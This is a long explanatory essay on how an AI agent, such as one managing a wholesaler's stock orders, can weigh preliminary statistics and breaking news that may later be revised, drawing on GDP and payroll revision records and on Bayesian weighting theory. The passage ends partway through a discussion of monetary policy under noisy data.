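# How AI agents should act on preliminary information known to be unreliable

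## What preliminary information is and why it changes

Preliminary information is information that its source publishes before the evidence is complete and may later change or withdraw. Governments publish early estimates of economic output and employment, and newsrooms publish first accounts of an accident, because people have to make decisions before anyone knows the full facts. AI agents now use this information too. An AI agent is software, usually built on a large language model, that pursues a goal over many steps and can take actions outside the conversation, such as placing orders, moving money or sending messages.

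Suppose a kitchenware wholesaler has put such an agent in charge of its stock, and the factory wants the spring order by 18 December 2026. On 4 December the agent reads the new US jobs figures. Economists had expected employers to add 90,000 jobs in November, as Paul Wiseman reported in PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026), but the first estimate was a loss of 6,000. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which compiles the figures, also lowered its earlier estimates in *The Employment Situation* (2026), from 60,000 new jobs to 3,000 for September and from 165,000 to 144,000 for October. Weaker hiring probably means fewer saucepans sold. But the first revision of the November figure is due on 8 January 2027, three weeks after the factory's deadline. The agent can order the usual quantity, order less, or look for terms that let it decide later.

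The −6,000 is a *first release*, the earliest value an agency publishes for a statistic, before all its source data are in. Some agencies, including the European Union's, call a very early first release a *flash estimate*. A *revision* is the later value minus the earlier one, so October's revision was −21,000. *Revisions to Gross Domestic Product, Gross Domestic Income, and Their Major Components* (Fixler, de Francisco and Schaaf, 2024) uses the same convention. A *vintage* is a data series as it stood on a given date. The early November vintage shows 60,000 new jobs for September, which was already the second estimate for that month, and the 4 December vintage shows 3,000. Anyone who wants to judge a November decision fairly needs the early November vintage. A *benchmark revision* is a periodic revision that aligns survey estimates with a near-complete count. *Revisable signal*, the broadest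 of these terms, covers any report, number or headline, including news, that its source may later change or withdraw.

### The GDP calendar

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of all the final goods and services a country produces in a period. The most complete evidence for it, such as tax records, reaches the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) months or years later. The agency publishes GDP in stages because, if it waited for the Economic Census, it could publish only once every five years (BEA, 2026).

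The advance GDP estimate comes out about 30 days after the quarter ends. In 2015, BEA still lacked complete data on inventories, foreign trade and consumer spending on services at that point (BEA 2015). Its statisticians filled the gaps with assumptions based partly on past trends, which they published in a technical note. About 45 percent of the estimate rested on early survey results that were open to revision. The Census Bureau's new advance trade report has since allowed BEA to fill the trade gap.

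The second estimate follows at about 60 days and the third at about 90. Each adds late survey responses and replaces some of the projections with actual data. BEA's *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) reported growth at an annual rate of 3.4 percent. Four weeks later, *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) raised the figure to 4.3 percent, mainly because investment and consumer spending turned out higher. BEA had printed the date and time of the second estimate at the end of the first release.

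After the third estimate, BEA normally leaves a quarter's figures unchanged until the annual update in September, which brings in different kinds of data. For the update of 30 September 2026, BEA's *Preview of the 2026 Annual Update of the National Economic Accounts* lists the Census Bureau's annual business survey, its survey of state and local government finances, federal budget data, farm income statistics and tabulations of tax returns. Some of these data take years to arrive. The tax returns were for 2023, because even preliminary figures for 2024 would not be ready in time.

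About every five years, BEA publishes a comprehensive update, which it describes as the point where the "best and final source data" enter for every component. The update also changes definitions. Thomas Lubik, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, gives the example in the Richmond Fed's *Understanding the Economy as Data Revisions Happen* (2026) that BEA at one point began to count intellectual property as investment. This kind of revision reflects a slight change in what the agency measures, not a mistake in the first release.

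Even the last of these figures is an estimate. Fixler and colleagues explain that nobody observes the true value of GDP, because statisticians assemble the figure from surveys and records that each contain errors. BEA can measure how far its successive estimates move, which it calls reliability, but not how far they are from the truth. An agent that waits for the "real" number can therefore get only a better estimate.

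### The payroll calendar

The jobs figure starts from a monthly survey of about 121,000 businesses and government agencies. BLS asks each how many people were on its payroll in the pay period that includes the 12th of the month. Collection for the first estimate lasts only 10 to 16 days (Congressional Research Service, *Current Employment Survey Monthly Revisions*, 2025), and many employers miss the deadline. Some pay their staff monthly and may have nothing to report yet (Hatch Maxfield, *Revisions in Payroll Data*, 2025), and government employers are often late. In 2024, an average of 60.4 percent of actively participating employers replied in time for the first estimate. The share rose to 89 percent by the second estimate, a month later, and to 90.9 percent by the third.

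Two other parts of the estimate also change. The survey cannot reach firms that have just opened, and firms that have closed do not answer it, so BLS estimates the net effect of openings and closures with a model based on past patterns. The Congressional Research Service warns that the model can make first estimates worse when the economy is changing fast, which is when people care most about them. BLS also adjusts for regular seasonal swings in hiring and recalculates the seasonal factors every month, so a past month's figure can change even if no employer has changed its reply. In one example from Hatch Maxfield, revisions raised two months' figures by a combined 56,000 jobs, half from late replies and half from new seasonal factors.

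The table follows the November 2026 figure through its future, on the assumption that BLS keeps to its usual calendar.

| Date | Estimate | What is new |
|---|---|---|
| 4 December 2026 | First | Replies from the first days of collection; the model for new and closed firms |
| 8 January 2027 | Second | Late replies, corrections, new seasonal factors |
| February 2027 | Third, together with the benchmark revision for March 2026 | A last round of replies; a near-complete job count for March 2026 |
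| February 2028 | Benchmark revision for March 2027 | The first benchmark count from a date after November 2026 |

The benchmark count comes mainly from the unemployment insurance tax records that nearly all employers must file. With each benchmark, BLS recalculates nearly two years of data, and five years of seasonally adjusted figures also change, according to its *Monthly Employment Situation Report*. The seasonally adjusted number for November 2026 will therefore keep changing, at least slightly, for years.

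BLS announces a preliminary benchmark revision in late summer but doesn't change the official series until February. BLS's *Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National)* (2026) put the revision for March 2026 at −79,000 jobs. From 28 August onward, then, an agent that downloaded the official series got a level of employment that BLS had publicly indicated was probably too high. The preliminary revision can also change. For March 2025 it was −911,000 jobs, and the final figure in BLS's *CES Benchmark Announcement* (2026) was −862,000.

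Late replies are only part of the uncertainty. The survey covers a sample, and Hatch Maxfield gives the standard error (the typical size of the error from asking only some employers) as about 82,000 jobs for a first estimate and 73,000 for a second. With errors that large, −6,000 is indistinguishable from zero, so BLS described November employment as "essentially unchanged", while PBS News ran the story under a headline about job cuts. The 96,000-job shortfall against the forecast is a little more than one standard error. If the wholesaler's agent could wait until January, it would learn something, but less than the word "revision" might suggest, because most of the sampling error would remain.

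The unemployment rate in the same news release, 4.0 percent in November, comes from a separate survey of households, and BLS does not ask people again a month later whether they had a job in November. Lubik names unemployment and consumer prices as series that are not revised. That is nearly right for unemployment, although BLS recalculates the seasonally adjusted rates once a year. An agent that treated everything in the 4 December release as equally provisional would be wrong about the unemployment rate, one of the two figures in the headline.

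### The life of a news report

A breaking news story goes through comparable stages, but no agency manages them. In an invented example, a resident near a container port films a column of smoke at 8:10 a.m. and posts the clip with the claim that the port is gone. At 8:30 a local news site quotes a dockworker who believes the main terminal is on fire. This is a single-source report, from someone who was in a position to see something but may have misjudged what it was. By 8:50 a dozen other sites carry the story, all quoting the same dockworker.

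Confirmation comes at 9:40, when the port authority and a reporter at the gate separately describe a fire in one warehouse. Their accounts count as confirmation because each knows about the fire independently. The dozen sites at 8:50 added no evidence, although software that counted articles would have rated the claim as widely supported. At noon the local site issues a correction saying that the terminal is open and the fire was in a storage building next to it. Two days later another outlet retracts its article on the cause because its only source had confused this fire with an earlier one. Unlike a correction, which replaces a detail and keeps the rest of the story, a retraction withdraws the claim, often without replacing it.

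Few stories go through every stage. Many first reports are right, and others are never confirmed or corrected. Old versions also stay online, so an agent that searches for the port on the third day may find the 8:30 version before the corrected one.

If the wholesaler's saucepans come through that port, its agent has much the same problem at 8:50 as it had with the jobs figure. Statisticians and reporters both publish early because a late answer would be of little use. They work from the sources that reply first and fill the gaps with guesses based on past experience. BEA projects a trend, for example, and a reporter assumes that a fire at a port is at the terminal. They replace these guesses when later information arrives.

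The main difference is that a statistic has a schedule and an error record, while news usually has neither. The agent knows the day and the minute of the next payroll estimate, and BLS publishes a table of every monthly revision to total payrolls since 1979, which shows how much a first release is usually revised. No one can say when a correction to the 8:30 report will appear, or whether there will be one, so an hour of silence might mean that the report was right or that nobody has checked it. Some outlets keep a list of their corrections, but an error rate can't be calculated from it because it leaves out the early claims that held up.

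### Honest incompleteness and falsehood

This section covers sources that do their best with partial evidence. Their early errors come from causes such as late replies and missing data, and follow a pattern that a reader can learn. Deliberate falsehood, such as a forged press release, a propaganda account or a doctored video, is a separate problem because a liar chooses when to lie and can adapt to whatever rule the reader follows.

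People do confuse incomplete data with dishonest data. In August 2025, President Trump fired the BLS commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, and alleged that the agency's data were "rigged". The American Action Forum's *Revisions Published With (Thankfully) Little Fanfare* recounts that he pointed to large revisions but gave no evidence of manipulation. The revisions to May and June that BLS had just announced had a more ordinary explanation. Nearly half of the change came from government employment, mostly in state and local education, and government employers often report late. A large revision shows that the first release was incomplete, not that the agency acted in bad faith. An agency that publishes its revisions lets readers discount its first releases correctly. This distinction is less clear in news, where an honest reporter may quote a source who is lying.

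### Two errors, and the gap between belief and action

Before the jobs report came out, the wholesaler's agent had its own estimate, called its *prior*. Suppose the prior was the economists' forecast of 90,000, and the reported figure was −6,000. The agent moves its estimate some fraction of the way from the prior to the reported figure, and that fraction is the *weight* it gives the report. With full weight its new estimate is −6,000, with no weight it stays at 90,000, and with a weight of one half it becomes 42,000. The right weight depends on the source's track record.

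*Over-trust* means giving a revisable signal more weight than its record justifies, and *over-discounting* means giving it less. An agent that over-trusts the −6,000 figure takes it as settled, concludes that hiring has stopped, and cuts the spring order. The wholesaler then has empty shelves if the figure is later revised up. If the agent instead over-discounts the figure, it reasons that these numbers always get revised, keeps its old estimate, and fills the warehouse with pans that nobody buys.

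The second error can look like prudence. In November, an agent might have dismissed September's figure of 60,000 because it was sure such a weak number would be revised up. The next estimate was 3,000, so that agent would have been further off than one that took the 60,000 at face value. The same holds for third-quarter GDP. Growth in the second quarter had been 2.2 percent, and an agent that adjusted the first third-quarter release of 3.4 percent toward that figure would have moved away from the later 4.3 percent. These two cases are little evidence of how revisions usually go, but they show that the possibility of a revision is no reason to expect one toward what the agent already believed.

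The weight an agent gives a report describes what it believes. What it does also depends on how much harm each mistake would do, whether it can wait, and *reversibility*, which is how fully and easily it can undo the action if the report proves wrong. If the factory lets customers cancel free of charge until 15 January, the agent can place the full order now and look again after the release on the 8th, even if it gives the weak November figure a great deal of weight. In the port case, the agent might think at 8:50 that the terminal is probably fine and still ask a second carrier for a quote, because asking takes almost no effort. An owner who saw only the order or the enquiry could not tell what the agent believed or whether it had made either error.

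## What archives of revised statistics show

The wholesaler's agent needs the track record of earlier first releases before it can decide how much weight to give the −6,000. The Federal Reserve Banks of Philadelphia and St. Louis keep that record for the main US statistics, in archives of past versions of the data.

An archive of revised statistics is a table with a row for each month or quarter and a column for each publication date. Each column is one vintage, and each row shows the history of one figure. The January 2025 row for US job growth starts at 143,000. BLS lowered the figure to 125,000 a month later and to 111,000 a month after that. In February 2026, BLS changed it again, to a loss of 48,000.

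Researchers must choose which later value to treat as final, and the choice affects every result. The San Francisco Fed's *Revisions to Payroll Employment Gains in Historical Context* (2026) compares the first release with the second, published a month later. The BLS table ends with the third release. Other researchers use the latest available vintage, which gives larger revisions and also includes changes in definitions. Two correct figures for the typical revision of the same statistic can therefore differ by a factor of two.

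### News and noise

In a 1984 paper on the money stock, written with David Runkle, and a 1986 paper on output, N. Gregory Mankiw and Matthew Shapiro distinguished two ways a first release can be wrong. Under the noise hypothesis, the agency measures the final value with an error, for example because of a small sample or a mistyped number, and later releases remove the error. Under the news hypothesis, the first release is the best possible forecast of the final value from everything known at the time, and later releases add facts that nobody had then.

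In symbols, noise means that first release = final value + error, where the error has nothing to do with the final value. News means that final value = first release + new information, where the new information has nothing to do with the first release. Two regressions can tell these apart:

revision = *a* + *b* × first release

revision = *c* + *d* × final value

| | Slope on first release, *b* | Slope on final value, *d* | Later vintages of growth |
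|---|---|---|---|
| Pure noise | Between −1 and 0 | 0 | Vary less |
| Pure news | 0 | Between 0 and 1 | Vary more |

News also requires *a* to be zero, and noise requires *c* to be zero. Otherwise the revisions would have a predictable average.

The slopes follow from the definitions. If first releases contain noise, an unusually high one probably contains a positive error, so the next revision will tend to be downward. Suppose that growth averages 2 percent, that its final values have a variance of 4 and that the noise has a variance of 1. Then *b* is −1/(4 + 1), or −0.2. A first release of 5 percent is 3 points above average, so the agent should expect a downward revision of 0.6 points, to 4.4 percent. If the revisions were pure news, the agent's best guess would stay at 5 percent.

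The slope on the final value is easy to misuse. Under pure news, quarters that end up with very low growth will mostly have had downward revisions. An analyst looking back at recessions will therefore correctly find that the first releases were too optimistic. But the agent can't use this on the day of the release, because it doesn't yet know which quarters will end up in a recession.

### Large revisions that nobody could predict

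Mankiw and Shapiro (1986), in *News or Noise?*, applied the tests to US gross national product (GNP), a measure of output close to GDP, for 1976 to 1982. They had five estimates for each quarter: one that BEA made 15 days before the quarter ended, three that it made 15, 45 and 75 days after, and the value as of February 1985. All five used the same definitions, so the revisions reflected changes in the evidence and not in what BEA counted.

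The revisions to real (inflation-adjusted) growth were large. Between the 15-day estimate and the final value, they had a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points at an annual rate. If the 15-day estimate was zero growth, a reader could be only 80 percent confident that the final figure would lie between −2.8 percent, a recession, and +2.8 percent, a healthy expansion.

But the 15-day estimate did not help predict the direction of the revision. Regressing the whole revision on that estimate gave a slope of −0.01, with a standard error of about 0.1. If the revisions had been pure noise, the spreads that Mankiw and Shapiro report would imply a slope of about −0.3. The same spreads imply a slope of about 0.24 when the revision is regressed on the final value, and that slope would be zero under pure noise. Growth also varied more in the later vintages, as expected if revisions reflect news,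 with a standard deviation of 4.0 points at 15 days and 4.6 in the final data.

Mankiw and Shapiro also found that Treasury bill rates, stock returns and the season of the year did not help predict the revisions. BEA did not share a habit that the economist William Nordhaus had found in many other forecasters, who corrected their errors too gradually, so that one upward correction tended to follow another.

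The regression used only 27 quarters, which is enough to reject a slope of −0.3 but not one of −0.1. Mankiw and Shapiro found one predictable revision, the small one between the 45-day and 75-day estimates, which was upward on average. When they started the sample in 1968, some tests rejected the news hypothesis. They suspected that adjusting the older data to 1980 definitions had caused this, but allowed that BEA's methods might also have improved.

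The ±2.8 range shows that the first GNP release was very uncertain, but Mankiw and Shapiro's result implies that it was still about the best available guess. An agent should therefore have kept the number and put a wide range around it, rather than discounting it and staying near its prior, as it might if it read only the range.

By contrast, the 1984 paper found that the Federal Reserve's first announcements of the money stock behaved like noisy measurements. Mankiw and Shapiro suggest that the difference might come from how each agency worked. BEA's staff met before each release to evaluate and adjust the estimates, while the Federal Reserve both measured the money stock and controlled it, and may have been reluctant to use judgment. If that is right, BEA had already discounted its estimates, and an agent that discounted them again would have made them less accurate.

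The result for total output may not hold for its parts either. The economist Philip Howrey had been able to forecast revisions to inventory investment, one component of GNP. Errors in the components may cancel out in the total.

### Other countries and other series

In *News and Noise in G-7 GDP Announcements* (2005), Jon Faust, John Rogers and Jonathan Wright tested whether GDP revisions in the G7 countries were predictable. Many revisions to quarterly growth in each country exceeded a full percentage point at an annual rate. US revisions were only very slightly predictable, which fits Mankiw and Shapiro's result. But for Italy, Japan and the United Kingdom, information available on the day of the announcement accounted for about half of the variability of later revisions. An agent that had learned from US data to take first releases at face value would have trusted first releases from those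 three countries too much.

S. Borağan Aruoba disputed even the American result in *Data Revisions Are Not Well Behaved* (2008). A well-behaved revision, in his sense, averages zero, is small compared with the movements of the statistic, and cannot be predicted from information available at the first release. He found that revisions to major US macroeconomic variables failed on all three counts.

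The two American results conflict less than they seem to. Mankiw and Shapiro studied one series over seven years, and Aruoba studied many. A test on 27 quarters can miss a weak but real pattern. A pattern can also be statistically clear but too weak to matter for a single release, as "very slightly predictable" suggests. The agent needs a separate record for each statistic and country, and some evidence that a correction would have worked on releases not used to estimate it.

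### The record today

*How Data Revisions and Uncertainty Affect Monetary Policy* (Lubik and Titcomb, 2026) compares first releases with the final reported values since the mid-1960s. The table gives the average and standard deviation of the revisions. Inflation here is the change in the price index for personal consumption expenditures (PCE), the measure the Federal Reserve prefers.

| Statistic | Period | Average revision | Standard deviation |
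|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, annual rate | 1965–1983 | +0.69 points | 2.74 points |
| GDP growth, annual rate | 1983–2025 | +0.35 points | 1.55 points |
| PCE inflation, annual rate | 1965–2000 | +0.07 points | 0.89 points |
| PCE inflation, annual rate | 2000–2025 | +0.09 points | 0.49 points |
| Monthly change in jobs | 1964–1983 | +35,700 | 116,300 |
| Monthly change in jobs | 2000–2025 | +800 | 106,000 |

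First estimates of GDP growth have been too low on average, even since 1983, and the difference is statistically significant. If revisions were pure news, they would average zero. An agent could add a third of a percentage point to each first release, but part of the average revision may come from changes in what BEA counts. Mankiw and Shapiro removed those changes from their data, and Lubik and Titcomb did not. The adjustment is also small compared with the uncertainty. If revisions follow a normal distribution, a first estimate of zero growth now has an 80 percent range from about −1.6 to +2.3 percent.

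That range is narrower than Mankiw and Shapiro's, but growth also varied less after 1983, so a smaller revision can be just as large relative to the changes a reader wants to detect. Smaller revisions alone therefore don't show that the first release deserves more weight than it used to.

BEA reports a much smaller figure. From 2000 to 2024, the mean absolute difference between its advance and third estimates of GDP growth was 0.52 percentage points, and that average has more than halved since 2010–2014. BEA's figure is smaller mainly because its comparison ends 90 days after the quarter, before the annual and comprehensive updates. A mean absolute difference is also a little smaller than a standard deviation, but if the revisions were normally distributed, 0.52 would correspond to a standard deviation of only about 0.65. Mankiw and Shapiro had found the same pattern, with revisions to the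 15-day estimate having a standard deviation of 0.9 points by the 75-day estimate and 2.2 by the final one.

In July, BEA put growth in the second quarter of 2026 at 1.5 percent, and its *GDP Price Index* (2026) gives the third estimate, from September, as 2.2 percent. The same release raised first-quarter growth from its third estimate of 2.1 percent to 2.5 percent. An agent whose contract depends on the third estimate can use BEA's half point as its guide, but one that wants to know how the economy was really doing needs the wider margin, because growth figures can still change after the third estimate.

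Payrolls show a similar difference. BLS reports that the first and third estimates of monthly job growth have differed by an average of 51,000 jobs, up or down, since 2003. An average-sized revision to the wholesaler's −6,000 would give a third estimate of −57,000 or +45,000. The Cleveland Fed's *BLS Benchmark Revisions* (2026) compares first estimates since 1980 with the latest revised figures. In a quarter of all months, the latest figure was at least 58,000 jobs lower than the first, and in another quarter it was at least 67,000 higher.

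Payroll revisions also come in runs, as Lubik and Titcomb found. In 2021, the third estimate was above the first in eleven months out of twelve, and the average upward revision across all twelve was 159,000 jobs. In 2025, the third estimate was below the first in all ten months for which BLS published both. Even so, the agent may be wrong to adjust each new release by the latest run of errors.

A run of revisions in the same direction is useful only if the agent sees it in time. Mankiw and Shapiro point out that successive revisions can be correlated and still be unpredictable, because the next first releases come out before anyone knows how the earlier ones will change. The annual payroll benchmark is an extreme case. BLS finds one error, in the March level of employment, and spreads it evenly over the preceding twelve months, so the archive shows twelve revisions in the same direction,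 all published on the same day.

The ordinary monthly revisions arrive sooner, so a run of them in the same direction can help an agent adjust first releases until the run ends. An agent that had learned from 2021 to add 159,000 to every first release would have been far off in 2022, when the average revision was −6,000.

Using the benchmarks from 2010 to 2025, the Cleveland Fed found that past benchmark revisions help predict later ones, although the relationship has weakened in recent years. The test does not show how much more accurate an agent's forecasts would become if it used past revisions.

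### Three payroll benchmarks

The benchmark revisions for the years to March 2024, 2025 and 2026 include two of the largest in recent decades and show how much the preliminary figure can change before it becomes final. BLS calculates the preliminary figure without seasonal adjustment, so the proper comparison is with the unadjusted final figure.

| Year to March | Preliminary, unadjusted | Final, unadjusted | Final, seasonally adjusted |
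|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | −818,000 | −598,000 | −589,000 |
| 2025 | −911,000 | −862,000 | −898,000 |
| 2026 | −79,000 | Due February 2027 | Due February 2027 |

In August 2024, BLS estimated that its survey had overstated employment in March of that year by 818,000 jobs. Six months later, it put the overstatement at 598,000. An agent that had subtracted 818,000 from the official level in August would have been 220,000 too low, but still closer than one that had kept the official level.

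For March 2025, the preliminary figure was closer to the final one, differing by only 49,000. BLS named two likely causes of the overstatement. Businesses had reported more employees to the survey than they later reported in their tax records, and businesses that did not answer the survey had fewer employees in those records than businesses that did. In February 2026, BLS reported that the final benchmark and new seasonal factors together cut job growth for calendar year 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, or from about 49,000 jobs a month to about 15,000.

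An agent that collects numbers from different pages can mistakenly compare seasonally adjusted figures with unadjusted ones. If it compared the unadjusted preliminary estimate of −911,000 with the adjusted final figure of −898,000, it would conclude that the estimate had moved by only 13,000. Baker (2026) makes a similar mistake in *Jobs Revisions Show Small Loss, Manufacturing Among Big Losers*, listing an adjusted −898,000 for 2025 next to an unadjusted −598,000 for 2024. The difference between the two years is 264,000 on the unadjusted figures and 309,000 on the adjusted ones.

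The preliminary revision for March 2026 was much smaller, at −79,000, or about 7,000 jobs a month. The previous two benchmarks had lowered monthly job growth by an average of about 50,000 and 72,000 before seasonal adjustment. An agent might have learned from them to subtract about 60,000 from every new payroll figure. If the preliminary figure holds, that would have been too much in every month of the following year.

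The day before the announcement, the economist Guy Berger thought a positive number was more likely than a negative one, which would have ended the streak of negative revisions (Berger, 2026, *The Preliminary Benchmark Revision Estimate*). The preliminary figure was slightly negative, but the last two were revised upward by 49,000 and 220,000 before they became final. Another upward revision near the top of that range would make the final figure positive in February, as Berger expected.

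Estimates for individual industries can also have larger percentage errors than the total. In the preliminary benchmark for March 2026, BLS lowered its estimate of retail employment by 154,600 jobs, or 1 percent, and wholesale employment by 86,200, or 1.4 percent. It raised transportation and warehousing by 135,100. These revisions largely cancelled, and BLS lowered total employment by only 0.1 percent. A kitchenware wholesaler probably cares more about shops than about the national total. An agent that applied the total's error record to the retail figure would trust that figure too much.

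### Final values and changing error rates

Every test described so far treats some later value as correct. The payroll benchmark is about as reliable as economic statistics get, since tax records cover about 97 percent of the jobs it counts. But those records also contain errors. Bernal and Khan describe one from 2022 in *BLS Establishment Survey National Estimates Revised to Incorporate March 2024 Benchmarks*. Some employers that provide services for the elderly and people with disabilities had misreported their employment, so BLS replaced the count for that industry with its own estimate, which was about 83,000 jobs higher.

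The benchmark revision is the difference between two separate counts, each with its own errors. When a business gives the survey one number and the tax office another, BLS attributes the difference to the survey. This convention is reasonable, but the archive contains no third count to check it against, so an agent trained to predict final values learns only to predict what BLS will eventually publish.

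Past errors may also be a poor guide to future ones. When BLS announced a preliminary revision of −818,000 in August 2024, the benchmark revisions of the previous ten years had averaged 0.1 percent of employment in either direction. The final revision for that March was 0.4 percent, and the next was 0.5 percent. The Cleveland Fed found no structural break in the benchmark revisions to monthly job growth since 1980, and considers the latest benchmark only marginally outside the normal range. That longer record is a better baseline than one calm decade, but a statistical test is unlikely to detect a change that began only two years ago.

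Falling initial response rates are one reason to suspect such a change. BLS had collected an average of 68.3 percent of replies by the first payroll estimate in 2020–2023, but only 60.4 percent in 2024, and the Cleveland Fed's most recent figure is just above 55 percent. Most of the missing replies still come in by the second estimate, so more of the evidence now arrives after the first release. This does little harm if late repliers resemble early ones, but if they differ, an error record from the years of higher response will make the first release look too reliable.

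Averages calculated from BLS's table of monthly revisions show that the first and third estimates differed by 51,000 in 2023, 48,000 in 2024 and 57,000 over the ten months available for 2025. These differences are well above the 19,000 to 34,000 of 2015–2019 but close to the average since 1979. The agent would reach different conclusions about the −6,000 depending on which of these periods it used for comparison.

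Methods also change. Since the January 2026 release, BLS has used current survey replies each month in its model for new and closed firms. Earlier errors came partly from a different procedure, and few revisions exist yet under the new one.

A sudden shock can make even a recent record of revisions useless for predicting the next one. For March 2020, when the pandemic reached the US labor market, BLS first reported a loss of 701,000 jobs, then two months later revised that to 1,373,000. The revision was about thirteen times the average since 2003. An agent that had put the usual margin around the first figure would have underestimated the losses by more than half a million jobs.

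## What theory says about belief and action

The archives show how much first releases have differed from later values. To use that record, an agent needs a rule for deciding from past errors how much weight to give a first release, and a second rule for choosing an action based on its updated belief.

### The weight on a noisy release

Suppose that the release differs from the true value only by noise. With *k* as the weight, the agent's new estimate is

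estimate = prior + *k* × (release − prior)

Two things can now go wrong. The agent ignores a share 1 − *k* of any real departure from its prior, and it absorbs a share *k* of the error. Let *V* be the variance of the true value around the prior and *E* the variance of the error. The agent's expected squared mistake is then

(1 − *k*)² × *V* + *k*² × *E*

A larger *k* shrinks the first term and increases the second. Setting the derivative to zero gives the weight with the smallest total:

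*k* = *V* / (*V* + *E*)

Suppose an agent expects GDP growth of 2.0 percent, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and the error in the first release has a standard deviation of 1.0 point. *V* is 2.25 and *E* is 1.0, so *k* is 2.25/3.25, or 0.69. If the release is 0.0 percent, the agent should move 69 percent of the way from 2.0 to 0.0, which gives an estimate of 0.6 percent. The error in this estimate has a standard deviation of 0.83 points, smaller than that of the prior or the release alone.

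The same arithmetic applies to the wholesaler's figure of −6,000 jobs, which has a standard error of about 82,000. If economists' forecasts typically miss the true change by 75,000 (an illustrative figure), *k* is 0.46 and the estimate is a weak gain of about 46,000 jobs rather than a loss.

An agent with an archive can also estimate *k* directly. When the prior is the average of the series, *k* is the slope from regressing final values on first releases. That slope is one more than the slope *b* in the noise test, so the earlier example's *b* of −0.2 gives a *k* of 0.8.

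### When a discount makes the estimate worse

If the revisions are pure news, the best estimate is the released figure of 0.0 percent, because that figure already reflects the agent's reasons for expecting 2.0 percent. Later revisions may still be large.

An agent that applies the weight of 0.69 anyway will estimate 0.6 when it should estimate 0.0. An agent that takes a noisy release at face value makes the opposite mistake, which is equally large in this example. Always discounting a first release is therefore no safer as a default than always believing it.

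(The agent may know something that the agency did not, such as the wholesaler's own sales in November. It can use that evidence even if public information can't predict the revision.)

Most statistics are a mixture. A formula that covers every case is

*k* = covariance of the release and the final value / variance of the release

which equals *V*/(*V* + *E*) for pure noise and 1 for pure news. If half the variance of the revisions in the GDP example were news and half noise, *k* would be 0.78 and the estimate 0.4 percent.

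Cunningham, Eklund and colleagues (2007), in *A state space approach to extracting the signal from uncertain data*, report that since 1993 the revisions to the first full estimates of quarterly British GDP growth had a variance of 0.08, against 0.07 for growth itself in the latest data. The revisions can't have been pure news, because growth would then have varied at least as much as they did. The formula implies a weight on the first estimate of at most about one half, whatever the mix of news and noise, so an agent that started from average growth should have moved no more than about halfway to that estimate.

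The right weight also depends on what the agent wants to know. Goto, Jacobs and van Norden (2025), in *Data-Driven Learning About Trend Productivity Growth*, estimated the trend in US productivity growth, and their model put little weight on first releases compared with figures published a year or more later. But the largest changes in the estimated trend came from productivity growth in later years. For example, official estimates of actual productivity growth in 2010 stayed around 3.0 percent, while the US Congressional Budget Office's estimate of underlying growth for that year started at 1.2 percent, fell to 0.6 and then jumped to 3.0 in March 2021.

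The wholesaler has this problem too, because it wants to know how many people will buy saucepans in spring. Even a perfectly measured hiring figure for November would be an imperfect guide to that. If the agent uses the November figure as a sign of the trend, *E* has to include ordinary fluctuations in hiring as well as survey errors.

### Bias and shared sources

Some first releases are too low or too high on average. Cunningham and colleagues model a published figure as the true value plus a bias and an error, so an agent should remove the bias before it applies the weight. For US GDP growth since 1983, that means adding the average revision of 0.35 points. Lubik and Titcomb put the median revision at 0.32, so a few extreme quarters don't explain the bias. An agent that sees a release of 0.0 percent should correct it to 0.35 percent, and its final estimate is then 0.9 percent if the revisions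 are otherwise noise, or 0.35 percent if they are otherwise news. Cunningham and colleagues let both the bias and the error variance shrink as a figure ages, so the right weight rises with each vintage.

A second report helps only as far as its error differs from that of the first. If *n* reports each have error variance *E* and any two of their errors have correlation *r*, their average has an error variance of

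*E* × (*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*)

Two independent reports of 0.0 percent growth would halve the error variance and raise *k* from 0.69 to 0.82. Twelve copies of one report, with *r* equal to 1, would leave *k* at 0.69. An agent that mistook the copies for independent reports would set *k* at 0.96 and estimate growth at almost 0.0 percent. When *r* is 0.5, any number of reports together carries no more information than two independent ones.

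The first and second payroll estimates overlap in this way because most of the employers are the same, so an agent should not treat them as independent evidence. Cunningham and colleagues use only the latest release in their model. This would be ideal if the agency always made full use of its earlier evidence, but they acknowledge that it doesn't always do so and that they dropped the older releases mainly to keep the model simple. Goto and colleagues average many releases. For an agent without a tested model of how successive releases relate, replacing the old figure with the new one is simpler and probably loses little.

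A claim in a news report is usually either true or false, so the agent needs a probability instead of an average. It can multiply the odds it gave the claim beforehand by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often such a report appears when the claim is true than when it is false. In the port example, suppose the smoke alone justified odds of 1 to 3, or 25 percent, that the main terminal was on fire. If a dockworker is seven times as likely to report a terminal fire when there is one as when there isn't, the report raises the odds to 7 to 3, or 70 percent.

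An independent witness of the same quality would raise the odds to 49 to 3, a probability of 94 percent. Another website quoting the same dockworker has a likelihood ratio close to 1, so it should leave the probability at about 70 percent. An agent that mistakes the website for a new witness will also arrive at 94 percent, which can change what it does.

### Acting on the best estimate

In one important case, the agent can forget its uncertainty once it has a best estimate. Suppose that its loss is the square of the distance between what it did and what would have been ideal, so that a mistake twice as large hurts four times as much. Its expected loss is then

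(act − best estimate)² + variance of what remains uncertain

The agent can make the first term zero by acting on its best estimate. It can't change the second term, the variance, which makes the agent worse off but doesn't affect which action is best. Economists call this result *certainty equivalence*.

*Indicator Variables for Optimal Policy* (Svensson and Woodford, 2003) extends the result to a central bank in an economy where prices depend on what people expect the bank to do. It assumes a linear model, a quadratic loss, and a public that has the same information as the bank. Under these assumptions, the bank can weight the data according to how noisy they are, without considering its goals, and then respond to the resulting estimate according to its goals, without adjusting further for the noise.

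This seems to contradict a well-known argument for caution. In *Monetary Policy Evaluation With Noisy Information* (1998; published in the *Journal of Monetary Economics* in 2003), Orphanides asked how strongly a central bank should react to figures that are partly wrong. He fitted a small model to the US economy of 1980 to 1992 and added errors as large as those he found by comparing the Federal Reserve staff's estimates at the time with the data available at the end of 1994. The bank in the model followed a simple rule based on inflation and the output gap, the difference between actual output and what the economy can sustain. The table shows how many percentage points the bank should move the real interest rate for each percentage point of inflation or the output gap, if it cares equally about the two.

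| Errors in the data | Response to inflation | Response to the output gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.12 | 2.61 |
| As large as the actual errors | 2.21 | 1.05 |
| Twice as large | 1.15 | 0.20 |

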